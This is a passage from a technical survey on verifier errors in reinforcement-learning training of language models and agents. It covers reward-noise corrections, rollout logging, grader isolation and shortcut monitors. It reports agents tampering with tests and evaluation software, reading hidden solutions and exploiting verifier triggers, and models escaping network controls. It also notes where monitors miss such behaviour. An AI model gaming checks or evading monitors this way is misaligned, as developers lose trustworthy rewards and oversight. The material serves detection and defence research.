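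They tested the forward correction with a rule-based checker for mathematics answers. During training, a small judge called TinyV re-examined about 10% of the answers the checker rejected. Its verdicts changed some rewards and provided a running estimate of the false-negative rate. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks.

| Model | Checker alone | Checker and TinyV | Checker, TinyV and forward correction |
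|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The gains over the checker alone are 1.4 to 2.4 points. When scored instead on how many problems they solved at least once in eight attempts, two of the four models improved and the other two did slightly worse.

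It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from correcting for errors. Random errors leave the average direction of the update unchanged, and the forward weights differ from the original rewards only by a constant, which has no effect on the average update. The benefit must therefore come from how the weights affect individual updates, for instance through GRPO's limit on update size. The main comparisons also don't include an uncorrected run with the same fixed scale, so some of the gain may come from dropping the division by the standard deviation.

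However, noisy rewards can do broader damage than slowing down learning, and both corrections seem to prevent it. The Llama model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with uncorrected noisy rewards. With either correction, it stayed at about 74%.

### Errors that depend on content

The corrections can help even when errors are not fully random. In one test, Cai and colleagues set the false-negative rate at 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 before training and 17.6 after training without correction. The backward correction raised the trained model's average to 31.2, and the forward correction raised it to 31.9.

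But neither correction can fix an error that the policy can trigger. In the "python" example, the verifier accepts both correct answers and wrong answers with the trigger. The backward correction gives both the same value, whatever error rates the developer enters, so it can't favor the correct ones. The forward correction has the same limit. Cai and colleagues describe the remaining bias as a covariance, which appears when the verifier's verdict on equally correct rollouts depends on features that the policy can make more or less common.

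Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction also failed when the answer keys contained the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. They found no test of either correction against an error that the policy could exploit.

### A second verifier, task repair and trusted labels

Other remedies add information about which verdicts are wrong.

| Remedy | What it can fix | Main weakness |
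|---|---|---|
| A second verifier for rejected rollouts | False negatives | Adds false positives of its own |
| Repairing tasks | Wrong keys and faulty tests | Covers only the problems an audit finds |
| Occasional trusted labels | Either kind of error, on the steps that use them | Stopping a collapse takes a lot of labels |

A second verifier makes the most sense when the first is a strict rule. In one audit of 226,000 answers that a rule had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that the study that introduced TinyV, a second verifier, used it to check every rejected answer and gained 2.6 to 2.8 points, while each training step took 6% longer. Cai and colleagues used TinyV without the forward correction and got worse results than with the rule alone for three of four models. They sent it only about a tenth of the rejected answers, so it could recover few of the correct ones,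 and identical answers could receive different rewards.

TinyV doesn't remove the first verifier's false positives, and neither does the combined rule and judge for long documents. The TinyV study didn't report how many new false positives TinyV added.

Repairing a task removes its error from every later step. In the weak-tests study, an audit of 16 sample programs per task predicted where the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives. In another project, an automated loop repaired 9 of 11 coding tasks that a policy could exploit, for $3.60. For wrong answer keys, rechecking them was the only remedy that worked.

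Trusted labels can also replace the verifier's rewards on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier once every 10 steps, and most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent the collapse with "python", they had to use the perfect verifier every second step. The policy usually kept the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every rollout, so its rewards gave no learning signal and all the learning came from the steps with trusted rewards.

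The runs used 256 rollouts per step for 500 steps. Using trusted labels at one step in ten would take 12,800 labels, and at one step in two would take 64,000. Few developers could get that many from people. A developer with a few hundred labels would probably do better to use them to find the trigger, so that the verifier can be repaired.

Choosing carefully which problems get trusted labels also helps. In experiments that used the policy's own majority answers as the answer key, trusted labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

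### From short answers to agents

Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 use a Qwen model. Most tasks are mathematical, few policies exceed 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run or one pairing of policy and judge. However, Egashira and colleagues found the contrast between random and repeatable errors in OLMo models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, so it has some support beyond Qwen.

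The survey's claim that no training studies of agentic verification exist yet is too strong. Before the survey's search ended, the Qwen team had published its experiments on coding agents that used shortcuts to pass their tests. *VeriCUA*, which trained a desktop agent on its judge's verdicts, appeared later.

Results from short tasks may not predict agents' performance well. One study in the survey found that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. *VeriCUA*'s judge was close to 81% accurate, yet its agent improved slightly, perhaps only by chance.

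None of these agent studies varied the verifier's error rate while holding everything else fixed, so the predictions about J remain untested for agents. An agent may have more chances to find a repeatable error in the verifier, because its actions can change the files and screens that the verifier checks.

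## Recording what the agent did and protecting the grader

After the harness deletes a rollout's copy of the environment, people can check whether the reward was right only by using the saved record. That record is good evidence only if the agent couldn't alter the record or the verifier.

### What to save

In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 30,395 successful tool-use runs. Their evidence record for each run contains an initial state they can restore, the actions and observations, the outcome, and the result of an executable check.

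The researchers restored saved states both to check tasks and to train the model. For some tasks, an agent first explored a system, and a model then wrote a task around what the agent had achieved. The researchers restored the initial state, had an agent do the task, and compared its final state with the one from the exploration, ignoring data that changes between runs for unrelated reasons. They also returned to chosen points in other runs, let the model try different actions, and trained it to prefer those that led to a passing check. Most of the gain came from training on successful runs, which raised a 30B model's score on τ²-bench from 52.4 to 85.1. The preference training then raised it to 88.2.

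Reinforcement learning needs a longer record because training also uses the policy's exact tokens and the software may change during the run. The table shows a possible record for one rollout of the invoice task. In this rollout, the agent did everything right but got no reward.

| Field | In this rollout | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Rollout 3 of 8, policy from step 240 | Which policy produced it, and which rollouts did GRPO compare it with? |
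| Initial state | Snapshot of the database, contract and scan | Was the task possible from here? |
| Model tokens | Every prompt, and each sampled token with its probability | Which choices did training reinforce or discourage? |
| Tool calls and results | Opened pages 9 and 47; saved €42.50 and €46.50; no reply for 30 seconds; reopened the record and found both prices | What did the agent try, and what did it see? |
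| File events | Read the contract and scan; wrote nothing | Did it touch files it shouldn't have? |
| Network events | 14 requests, all to the accounting application | Did it get help from outside the task? |
| Final state | Record 118 correct; nothing else changed | Did it do the work? |
| End status | The agent stopped by itself | Did something interrupt the run? |
| Reward parts | Record 1, no other changes 1, closing message 0, total 0 | Which check decided the reward? |
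| Parser input and output | Input "42.5 and 46.50"; output only 46.50 | Did the verifier read the message correctly? |
| Versions | Harness 3.2, verifier 1.4, parser 2.1 | Would other software give another verdict? |

The parser, the program that extracts values from the closing message, recognised only amounts with two decimal places. It missed "42.5", so the verifier rejected a correct rollout. If the developer had saved only the total reward of 0, this rollout would have looked the same as one in which the agent changed nothing.

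### Keeping versions fixed and recorded

Because the record includes the parser's input, the developer can run a corrected parser on old rollouts without running the agent again. But switching parsers halfway through a group can do more damage than the original fault. Suppose all eight rollouts contain the correct answer, "42.5", which the old parser rejects and the new one accepts. If the old parser grades all eight, the group contributes nothing to the update. If each parser grades four, GRPO gives an advantage of −1 to the four that the old parser rejected and +1 to the other four, though all eight are equally good.

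IQuest Research, which trained the open-weight coding model described in *IQuest-Q1* (2026), compares rollouts of a task only if they ran under the same harness and verifier version.

In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) links every number to a manifest, a file that describes the run behind it. When an evaluation result can no longer be reproduced, Verma first checks the sample size, the token-sampling settings and the answer extractor. When outputs change after a speed-up, Verma first compares them with rollouts at standard 16-bit precision. Both checks require the developer to have recorded these settings.

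Published work often lacks records of what the agent did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. Of these, 83% came with code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The developers may have kept records they did not publish.

### How a log can mislead

A log may record what the agent requested instead of what happened. For example, "Updated record 118" could be the harness's summary of a call that the application rejected. In the sample record, by contrast, the save appeared to fail because no reply arrived, but the database had stored the prices. The log therefore needs to include the exact call, the raw response and the final state.

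In long runs, many harnesses use *compaction*, replacing older messages with a short summary to save space. If the log keeps only the latest version of the conversation, a reader sees the summary instead of the messages the agent had when it acted.

Even an exact copy of the text can give the training algorithm the wrong tokens. Suppose the policy writes "42.50" as the tokens "42", ".5" and "0". The harness receives text, and converting it back into tokens may produce "42", "." and "50". Training would then change the probabilities of tokens the policy never chose. Saving the original token numbers prevents this problem, which is called *retokenisation drift*.

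A reward of zero can also hide the cause of a failure. *IQuest-Q1* describes three responses:

- If the policy caused the failure, training learns from it.
- If the environment or harness failed for reasons unrelated to the policy, training ignores the rollout.
- If the verifier failed, training can't use the rollout.

A tool may time out because a server is slow or because the agent started a command that never ends, and it can be hard to tell which. If training ignores every timeout, a policy that is about to fail can avoid a negative advantage by causing a timeout. This would be worth suspecting if the timeout rate climbed during training while the servers worked normally for other jobs.

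### How Polar records a harness from outside

Adapting a harness to a training program takes work and can change how the harness behaves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, leave the harness unchanged and record its exchanges with the model. They direct its model calls to a proxy, a program between the harness and the servers that run the policy. For each call, the proxy does the following:

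1. It identifies the message format, since different model providers use different ones.
2. It translates the request for the servers and asks them to return token probabilities.
3. It stores the messages, the prompt's tokens, the sampled tokens with their probabilities, and the reason the model stopped.
4. It translates the reply into the format the harness expects.

One coding task can involve hundreds of calls, and each prompt may repeat most of the previous one. Polar joins two calls into one training sequence only if the new prompt starts with exactly the same tokens as the previous prompt. Let $p_1$ be the first prompt, $a_m$ the tokens the policy sampled in call $m$, and $u_m$ what the harness added afterwards, such as a tool result. The joined sequence is

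$$p_1,\ a_1,\ u_1,\ a_2,\ u_2,\ \dots,\ a_K$$

Training adjusts only the probabilities of the $a$ tokens. Compaction changes the start of the prompt, so Polar begins a new sequence there. It also begins a new sequence when the harness starts a second agent to help. If a run times out, Polar keeps the calls made so far and marks the run as timed out.

Over three training steps, joining calls reduced the number of updates from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 minutes to 35.2. Xu and colleagues also tried treating each call as a separate example and giving each one the run's final reward. They observed significant reward hacking, which they attribute to poor credit assignment.

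The joined sequence contains the tokens the policy wrote, which may differ from the tokens it read on later calls. Before the second call, the harness sends the first reply back as text and the server converts it into tokens again. The policy reads these new tokens when it samples $a_2$, but the training sequence contains the original $a_1$. The difference could be larger if a harness removes the model's reasoning from earlier replies. Polar compares tokens only for the previous prompt, but it also compares messages, which may catch some of these cases. *IQuest-Q1* avoids the problem by building each new request from the saved tokens and the new observations.

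A proxy receives only the harness's report of a tool's result, so the developer needs file, network and database logs from the environment to know what the tool did.

### How much the harness changes results

Xu and colleagues trained the same 4B model separately in four coding harnesses, then tested each version on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it was trained in.

| Harness | Before training | After training |
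|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% |

The model gained most in Codex, 22.6 points, probably because Codex's tools were unfamiliar to it. Much of that gain may come from learning to use the harness rather than from getting better at fixing bugs.

The harness affects stronger models' scores too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, on which the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

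Part of the difference in scores between harnesses can come from how well the researchers connected each one to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that one harness in the Claw-SWE-Bench study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. It also compared changing the harness with rerunning the same one, and found real effects for particular pairs of model and harness, but their direction depended on the model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that a different harness can reverse the ranking of models. A developer therefore can't correct for a change of harness by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

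The harness also affects what a policy learns. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided a harness into five components: system prompt, tools, observation format, context handling and workflow. Three versions of each component gave 243 possible harnesses. They trained a 4B model with GRPO in either one harness or 18, then tested it in 18 others and in Claude Code. The table gives its scores on JobBench-Easy, a set of professional tasks.

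| Training | 18 new combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.16 | 6.78 |
| One harness | 10.24 | 5.79 |
| 18 harnesses | 13.55 | 14.83 |

Training in one harness raised the score in the new combinations but lowered it by one point in Claude Code. That drop is small, and the same model improved in Claude Code on two other benchmarks. The advantage of training in 18 harnesses is more convincing because it appeared on all three benchmarks.

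The five components are also a good list of what a harness version should cover. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a finding that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, mostly to change prompts, tools and context management. If a harness updates itself during a training run, the reward may rise or fall even though the policy hasn't changed.

### Three layers of protection

IQuest Research protects its training tasks before, during and after each run. The last column applies the same approach to the invoice task.

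| Layer | What IQuest Research does | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the environment | Removes files and project history that reveal the solution, or builds a fresh environment | Leave out the reference database and any backup with the right prices |
| Restrict access during the run | Limits network access and blocks tool calls that would retrieve solutions or hidden tests | Allow requests only to the accounting application |
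| Audit afterwards | Uses rules and a language model to check commands, tool outputs and submitted work | Look for attempts to open the verifier's files |

The way to clean the environment depends on the task. For code repairs, *IQuest-Q1* keeps the project's history only up to the version the agent starts from. For ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation but not the original repository.

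The system tells the agent when it blocks a call, and the agent can continue by legitimate means. The blocking rules come from cheating the team has already observed, so they can miss new methods. Rules that are too broad also cause false negatives, for example by blocking a package that a correct solution needs. The audit helps with new methods because the team excludes confirmed cheating from training and uses the findings to improve the rules. The paper's account of the three layers gives no detection rates, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

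### Keeping the grader out of reach

If the verifier for the invoice task is a script on the agent's computer, an agent that can run commands there could read the expected prices from the script, edit the checks, or write a passing result itself. The reward would then be no more reliable than the agent's claim that it finished the task.

A safer procedure is to stop the agent, copy out its work, and run the verifier somewhere the agent has never had access to. Xu and colleagues do this for code by applying the final patch in a fresh container and running the tests there. This discards any other changes the agent made to its original container, such as edited tests or altered system programs.

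The fresh container still has to run the agent's code, which could interfere with the tests. The program that assigns and stores the reward should therefore run outside that container too. It should flag a missing or malformed test report for investigation, since the agent's code may have caused it.

Some work, such as an unsaved edit in a desktop application, is hard to move out of the agent's environment, so the final-state checks described earlier have to examine it there. The verifier can check saved invoice records from another computer by querying the database through a read-only account whose password the agent never receives. The reference values and the logs should also stay on computers the agent can't reach, or it could erase the evidence of what it did.

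These barriers can fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around controls on internet access and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the public internet despite OpenAI's restrictions, and the company stopped the run, according to an OpenAI report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

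Between these incidents, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new controls designed to prevent one compromised workload or service alone from giving access to the internet. The September failure suggests that a developer should plan for a barrier to fail even after strengthening it. If the logs and the grader share a barrier with the agent's workspace, a single failure can expose all three.

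### Storage, sampling and privacy

Tokens take little space to store. Runs in *Davinci-Tool* average about 13,000 tokens, so one run needs about 105 kilobytes at four bytes for each token's ID and four for its probability. Bai and colleagues trained for 300 steps with 16 tasks per step and 8 rollouts per task, or 38,400 rollouts in total. If those rollouts were as long as the *Davinci-Tool* average, their tokens and probabilities would fit in about 4 gigabytes.

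Saving the full prompt for every call takes much more space because each prompt repeats the text of earlier ones. In a set of coding runs that Xu and colleagues generated with Polar, the model replied 51 times per run on average. If each call adds the same amount of text, saving all 51 prompts takes 26 times as much space as saving the longest one. A log can avoid this repetition by storing the shared beginning of the prompts once.

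Snapshots of the environment usually take the most space. If each final state is a 1-gigabyte disk copy, 38,400 of them need about 38 terabytes. Saving one initial state per task and only the changes for each rollout might reduce this to 1 megabyte per rollout, or 38 gigabytes in total.

If that is still too much, the developer can save the tokens, tool calls, reward parts and versions for every rollout, but full snapshots for only a sample. If the developer randomly samples accepted and rejected rollouts separately, the sample can also help estimate the error rates described earlier.

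Random samples can miss rare events. If one rollout in 1,000 tampers with the verifier, a run of 38,400 contains about 38 such rollouts. A 1% sample would miss all of them about 68% of the time. The harness should also save a snapshot whenever a rule flags something unusual, such as a blocked request or an attempt to open a protected file. It has to apply these rules before it deletes the environment.

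Reading the records also takes compute. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the runs it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. Its system runs small detectors on every token and sends only suspicious cases to larger models.

Complete records can also contain private information. A real invoice may show names and bank details, and a tool call may include a password. Replacing these details in the log protects people but changes the tokens, so the developer can no longer reproduce the training update exactly. The simplest solution is to fill the training environment with invented companies and temporary passwords. *IQuest-Q1* takes an intermediate approach, basing some coding tasks on patterns from usage logs stripped of identifying details.

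When real data is unavoidable, the developer can encrypt the original record, let only a few people read it, and give other reviewers a redacted copy. The original should also have a deletion date, and any audit that needs the exact tokens or documents has to happen before then.

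## Finding rewarded shortcuts and deciding how to score them

An agent can reach the right final state by a route the developer wouldn't accept. Suppose the agent in the invoice task finds a leaked copy of the reference database and copies the correct prices from it. Record 118 then looks the same as if the agent had read the contract and the scan, so a final-state check accepts it. The developer can detect the shortcut only by checking the trajectory. Rewarding this run teaches the policy to look for leaked answers, which won't exist when a company gives it new invoices.

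The same action can be legitimate in one task and a shortcut in another. Programmers often look up existing fixes, but looking one up defeats the purpose of a training task meant to teach debugging. The developer therefore has to decide which actions are off limits in each task before anyone can look for violations.

### Kinds of shortcut in coding tasks

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team used an automated review to find suspicious behaviour in its training rollouts. The team had already removed later changes from each project's history and switched off network access where the task didn't need it.

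| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Share of these that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

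Overall, 60.0% of rollouts passed. Rollouts that used the first five behaviours passed less often than this, so the team concludes that cleaning the environment had reduced the advantage of those behaviours. Retrieving the solution was rare but still gave an advantage.

That conclusion doesn't follow from these averages, because GRPO compares rollouts of the same task. Suppose agents tamper with the evaluation software only on hard tasks, where 41% of the rollouts that tamper pass but only 10% of the others do. The 41% is well below the overall average of 60%, yet GRPO would strongly reinforce the tampering. A developer can find out whether a shortcut raises the pass rate by comparing rollouts within each task.

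### The Qwen team's behaviour monitor

Because the policy could still find shortcuts in a cleaned environment, the team added a monitor that reads whole trajectories during training. It works in a cycle:

1. The harness logs the agent's commands, network requests, version-control operations, opened and edited files, and final patch.
2. The monitor compares this record with a set of risk patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the information that might leak, and the response.
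3. If a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, a penalty on individual tokens lowers the reward for the suspicious behaviour.
4. After each training interval, an agent reviews a sample of new trajectories, with priority for those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
5. The team adds any recurring new shortcut to the patterns before the next interval.

For the invoice task, one pattern could cover attempts to open the verifier's files, which might reveal the correct prices.

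The periodic review matters because fixed patterns, like IQuest Research's blocking rules, can miss new shortcuts. Prioritizing rollouts that passed also makes sense, since training reinforces them. But the reviewer is a model too, and may miss a shortcut that looks like ordinary work.

The team compared training with and without the monitor on three benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of rollouts that passed the tests, with the totals added.

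| Benchmark | Without monitor: unflagged + flagged = total | With monitor: unflagged + flagged = total |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 + 41.35 = 77.84 | 64.98 + 0.70 = 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 + 23.76 = 74.49 | 66.33 + 0.84 = 67.17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 + 20.61 = 54.04 | 50.27 + 0.13 = 50.40 |
| Average | 40.22 + 28.57 = 68.79 | 60.53 + 0.56 = 61.09 |

With the monitor, flagged passes fell, as noted earlier, and unflagged passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53% on average. The total pass rate fell from 68.79% to 61.09%, so a developer who tracked only test results would have concluded that the monitor made the policy worse. Without the monitor, test results could stay high late in training while unflagged passes dropped sharply.

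The monitor that shaped the training also decides which passes are flagged. A separate audit of unflagged passes could show whether the policy had switched to shortcuts the monitor can't recognise. If independent reviewers examined 100 of them, chosen at random, and found no shortcuts, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share with shortcuts would still be about 3%. Because unflagged passes make up 60.53% of all rollouts, undetected shortcuts could account for up to 1.8% of all rollouts, three times the share that are still flagged passes.

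### Planting shortcuts that record their own use

A developer can avoid having to recognise a shortcut by planting one and automatically recording whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) does this with text-based games. A program between the agent and the game handles every action and gives the agent a simulated set of files. Depending on the game, the files contain the solution, source code with an exploitable bug, or an opponent's instructions. For each planted shortcut, a fixed rule determines whether an action used it, so nobody has to interpret the trajectory.

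Twelve models took a planted shortcut in 17.2% of trajectories on average, but the rate varied widely between shortcuts. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of trajectories and the hidden solution in 10%. A low rate for one shortcut is therefore weak evidence of a low rate for another.

In five models tested more closely, the hacking rate generally rose as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacking made it less common but didn't eliminate it. When three models played ten games in a row with the earlier games in memory, a model that had used the hidden solution once almost always used it again. The researchers call this "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the model already had the solution's location in memory.

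In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (August 2026), Roth, Bercovich and Efroni applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder named "admin" and logged every access to them. Five models attempted each task under five sets of instructions.

GPT-5.6 Sol opened at least one planted file in 34.5% of runs when given no warning. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions lowered this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solutions or tests lowered it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened planted files in 47.7% of runs with no warning, 59.8% with the general warning, and 16.3% when told not to read the folder.

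The researchers consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a developer can't name a shortcut nobody has found yet. In that condition, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run. A monitor that reads only the end of a long trajectory would miss many first accesses.

The log is reliable evidence that an agent opened a file, but not that it did anything wrong. The note in the folder, as printed, only explains what the files are for, although the paper describes it as an instruction not to explore the folder. In a run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. That run counts as a hack under the log-based measure, although the agent had broken no stated rule and hidden nothing. An agent that searched every file for a keyword could also trigger the log by accident.

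Roth and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound on reward hacking because the log records only the planted shortcuts. But the rates could also be too high if they include accidental or permitted accesses.

Both studies tested models that had already been trained. During training, planted shortcuts could provide trusted labels for testing a monitor. If the log shows that 50 rollouts used the planted solution and the monitor flags 35 of them, it missed 30% of known cases. The developer shouldn't let these rollouts keep their reward, or training will teach the policy to use the shortcut. But if the developer penalises them, the policy might learn only to avoid folders that look like traps.

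### Comparing visible and hidden checks

Another method compares scores on checks the policy can run with scores on checks it can't see. In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Choubey, Saxena and colleagues trained a 4B model to build web pages. During a run, the policy could use a tool that measured some aspects of the design against relaxed thresholds. Hidden graders, running on computers outside the policy's workspace, then measured all the accepted aspects against stricter thresholds.

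For aspects that both sets of checks covered, the researchers tracked the gap

$$\Gamma = \bar S_{\text{visible}} - \bar S_{\text{hidden}}$$

Some gap between the visible and hidden scores is normal because their thresholds differ, so how the gap changes over time matters more than its size. Suppose the visible score rises from 0.70 to 0.90 and the hidden score from 0.65 to 0.75. Both scores have improved, but the gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.15, which suggests the policy is fitting the visible checks.

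The gap reached 0.06 on the kinds of task used in training. Choubey and colleagues attribute this to the tool being available throughout, and suggest changing the visible checks with each pass through the data. The result comes from one small model in one domain, so 0.06 isn't a useful threshold for other projects.

The hidden graders also determine the reward, so the policy can gradually learn to satisfy them without seeing them. Choubey and colleagues therefore keep another score, from experts or a separate judge, that never enters the reward. If, on a group of tasks, the reward from judges rises while this score stays flat or falls, they suspend the group until a person has reviewed it.

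The three methods detect different things, and a developer could use them together.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour monitor | Known shortcuts on any task | Shortcuts outside its patterns |
| Planted shortcut | Every access to the planted material | All other shortcuts, and the reason for the access |
| Visible-hidden gap | Work fitted too closely to the visible checks | Copied solutions, which pass both sets of checks |

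### Why training records aren't enough

Each of these methods adds information from outside the reward, such as rules about suspicious behaviour, knowledge of where a shortcut is, or a second set of checks. Moya, Thornley and Lin showed mathematically in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026) why some outside information is necessary.

Let $p$ be the share of responses the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the share of correct responses is

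$$p_G = p(1-q)$$

Training can raise $p$ while $p_G$ falls. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%. The reward has improved, but responses that are both accepted and correct have fallen from 40% to 36% of all responses.

You can't tell from the training record alone whether the verifier is accepting wrong responses. Suppose two worlds have the same policy, tasks and verifier, but every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so both worlds produce the same responses, rewards and updates with the same probabilities. An alarm based on the record would therefore go off equally often in both, even if the record included every probability and gradient.

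Moya and colleagues extend the argument to individual responses. For any accepted response and any method of predicting its correctness from the record, there is a possible truth under which the prediction is wrong at least half the time. No adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses, because the errors and the correct responses could swap places without changing the record.

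The result assumes that the verifier stays the same throughout training, that it makes no false negatives, and that the record contains no other evidence of correctness. The proof also allows any division of accepted responses into right and wrong, even unreasonable ones. If a task asks for a discount starting at 250 parts and the patch starts it at 251, a reader can see the mistake by comparing the patch with the request.

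The theorem therefore shows that a monitor needs some assumption or knowledge about what counts as correct, not that monitors are useless. Logging more tokens or training for longer can't replace that knowledge. The Qwen team's monitor gets it from its risk patterns, so its accuracy depends on how good those patterns are.

Moya and colleagues use outside labels from an audit that checks whether some of the accepted responses are correct. They calculate which change to the policy would make the audited errors less likely, then remove the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. If the acceptance rate stays the same and accepted errors become rarer, correct responses must become more common. The guarantee requires the audit to cover all the accepted errors the policy makes, although partial coverage can work if the audited errors resemble the others.

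They tested the correction on a model with half a billion parameters that had to replace digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. Supervised training first gave the model a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct answers was 97.2% with audits of every accepted response and 95.2% with audits of a random quarter of them.

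This was an easy case for partial auditing because one repeated trick caused the errors, and the audits were never wrong. If each task had its own error, labels from a quarter of the responses would be much less informative about the rest. Partial auditing can also require many labels. In a run of 38,400 rollouts with half accepted, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses would take 4,800.

The outcome also depends on how many accepted responses are wrong at the start. In simpler simulations without audits, the share of correct responses kept rising when 10% of accepted responses were initially wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when half were. Audits could therefore be especially valuable early, before the shortcut becomes common.

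### Failing, discarding or accepting flagged runs

When a monitor flags a run that passed, the developer can count it as a failure, leave it out, or accept it. This choice can greatly change an evaluation's result.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

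We can apply the same three treatments to the Qwen team's averages. For the middle row of the table, we divide unflagged passes by all unflagged rollouts on each benchmark, then average the results.

| Treatment of flagged runs | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Qwen model, no monitor in training | Qwen model, monitor in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | 40.2% | 60.5% |
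| Discard | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 65.7% | 61.4% |
| Accept | Over 270 hours | 68.8% | 61.1% |

METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Accepting the flagged runs gives a value far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as failures is METR's standard method, but it assumes the model couldn't have solved those tasks legitimately. Other benchmark results and the general trend led METR to believe the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

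For the Qwen model, whether the monitor appears to have helped depends on how flagged runs are scored. Training with the monitor raised the score by 20 points if flagged runs count as failures, but lowered it by 4 if the developer discards them and by 8 if they count as successes. The 20-point rise came from having many more unflagged runs, since the pass rate among them fell. That drop doesn't prove the model got worse at fixing bugs. Without the monitor, the model may have used shortcuts mostly on harder tasks, which would leave easier ones among its unflagged runs.

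Discarding runs is a poor default for evaluations because the missing runs are unlikely to be a random sample. Reporting all three figures shows readers how much the result depends on how those runs are handled.

In training, the score given to flagged passes also determines what the policy learns. The next table shows GRPO's advantages for two groups of eight rollouts. Group A has two unflagged passes, two flagged passes and four failures. Group B has two flagged passes and six failures. In the last row, flagged passes get a reward of −1 instead of 0.

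| Treatment | A: unflagged pass | A: flagged pass | A: failure | B: flagged pass | B: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Discard | +1.41 | No update | −0.71 | No update | 0 |
| Fail | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalise | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

Scoring flagged runs as failures works well in group A, but in group B it gives all eight rollouts the same reward, so training does not discourage the shortcut. Groups like B are probably common on hard tasks, where both studies of planted shortcuts found more hacking. A separate penalty solves this problem by giving flagged runs a lower reward than ordinary failures, but in group B it also reinforces six wrong answers just because they weren't flagged.

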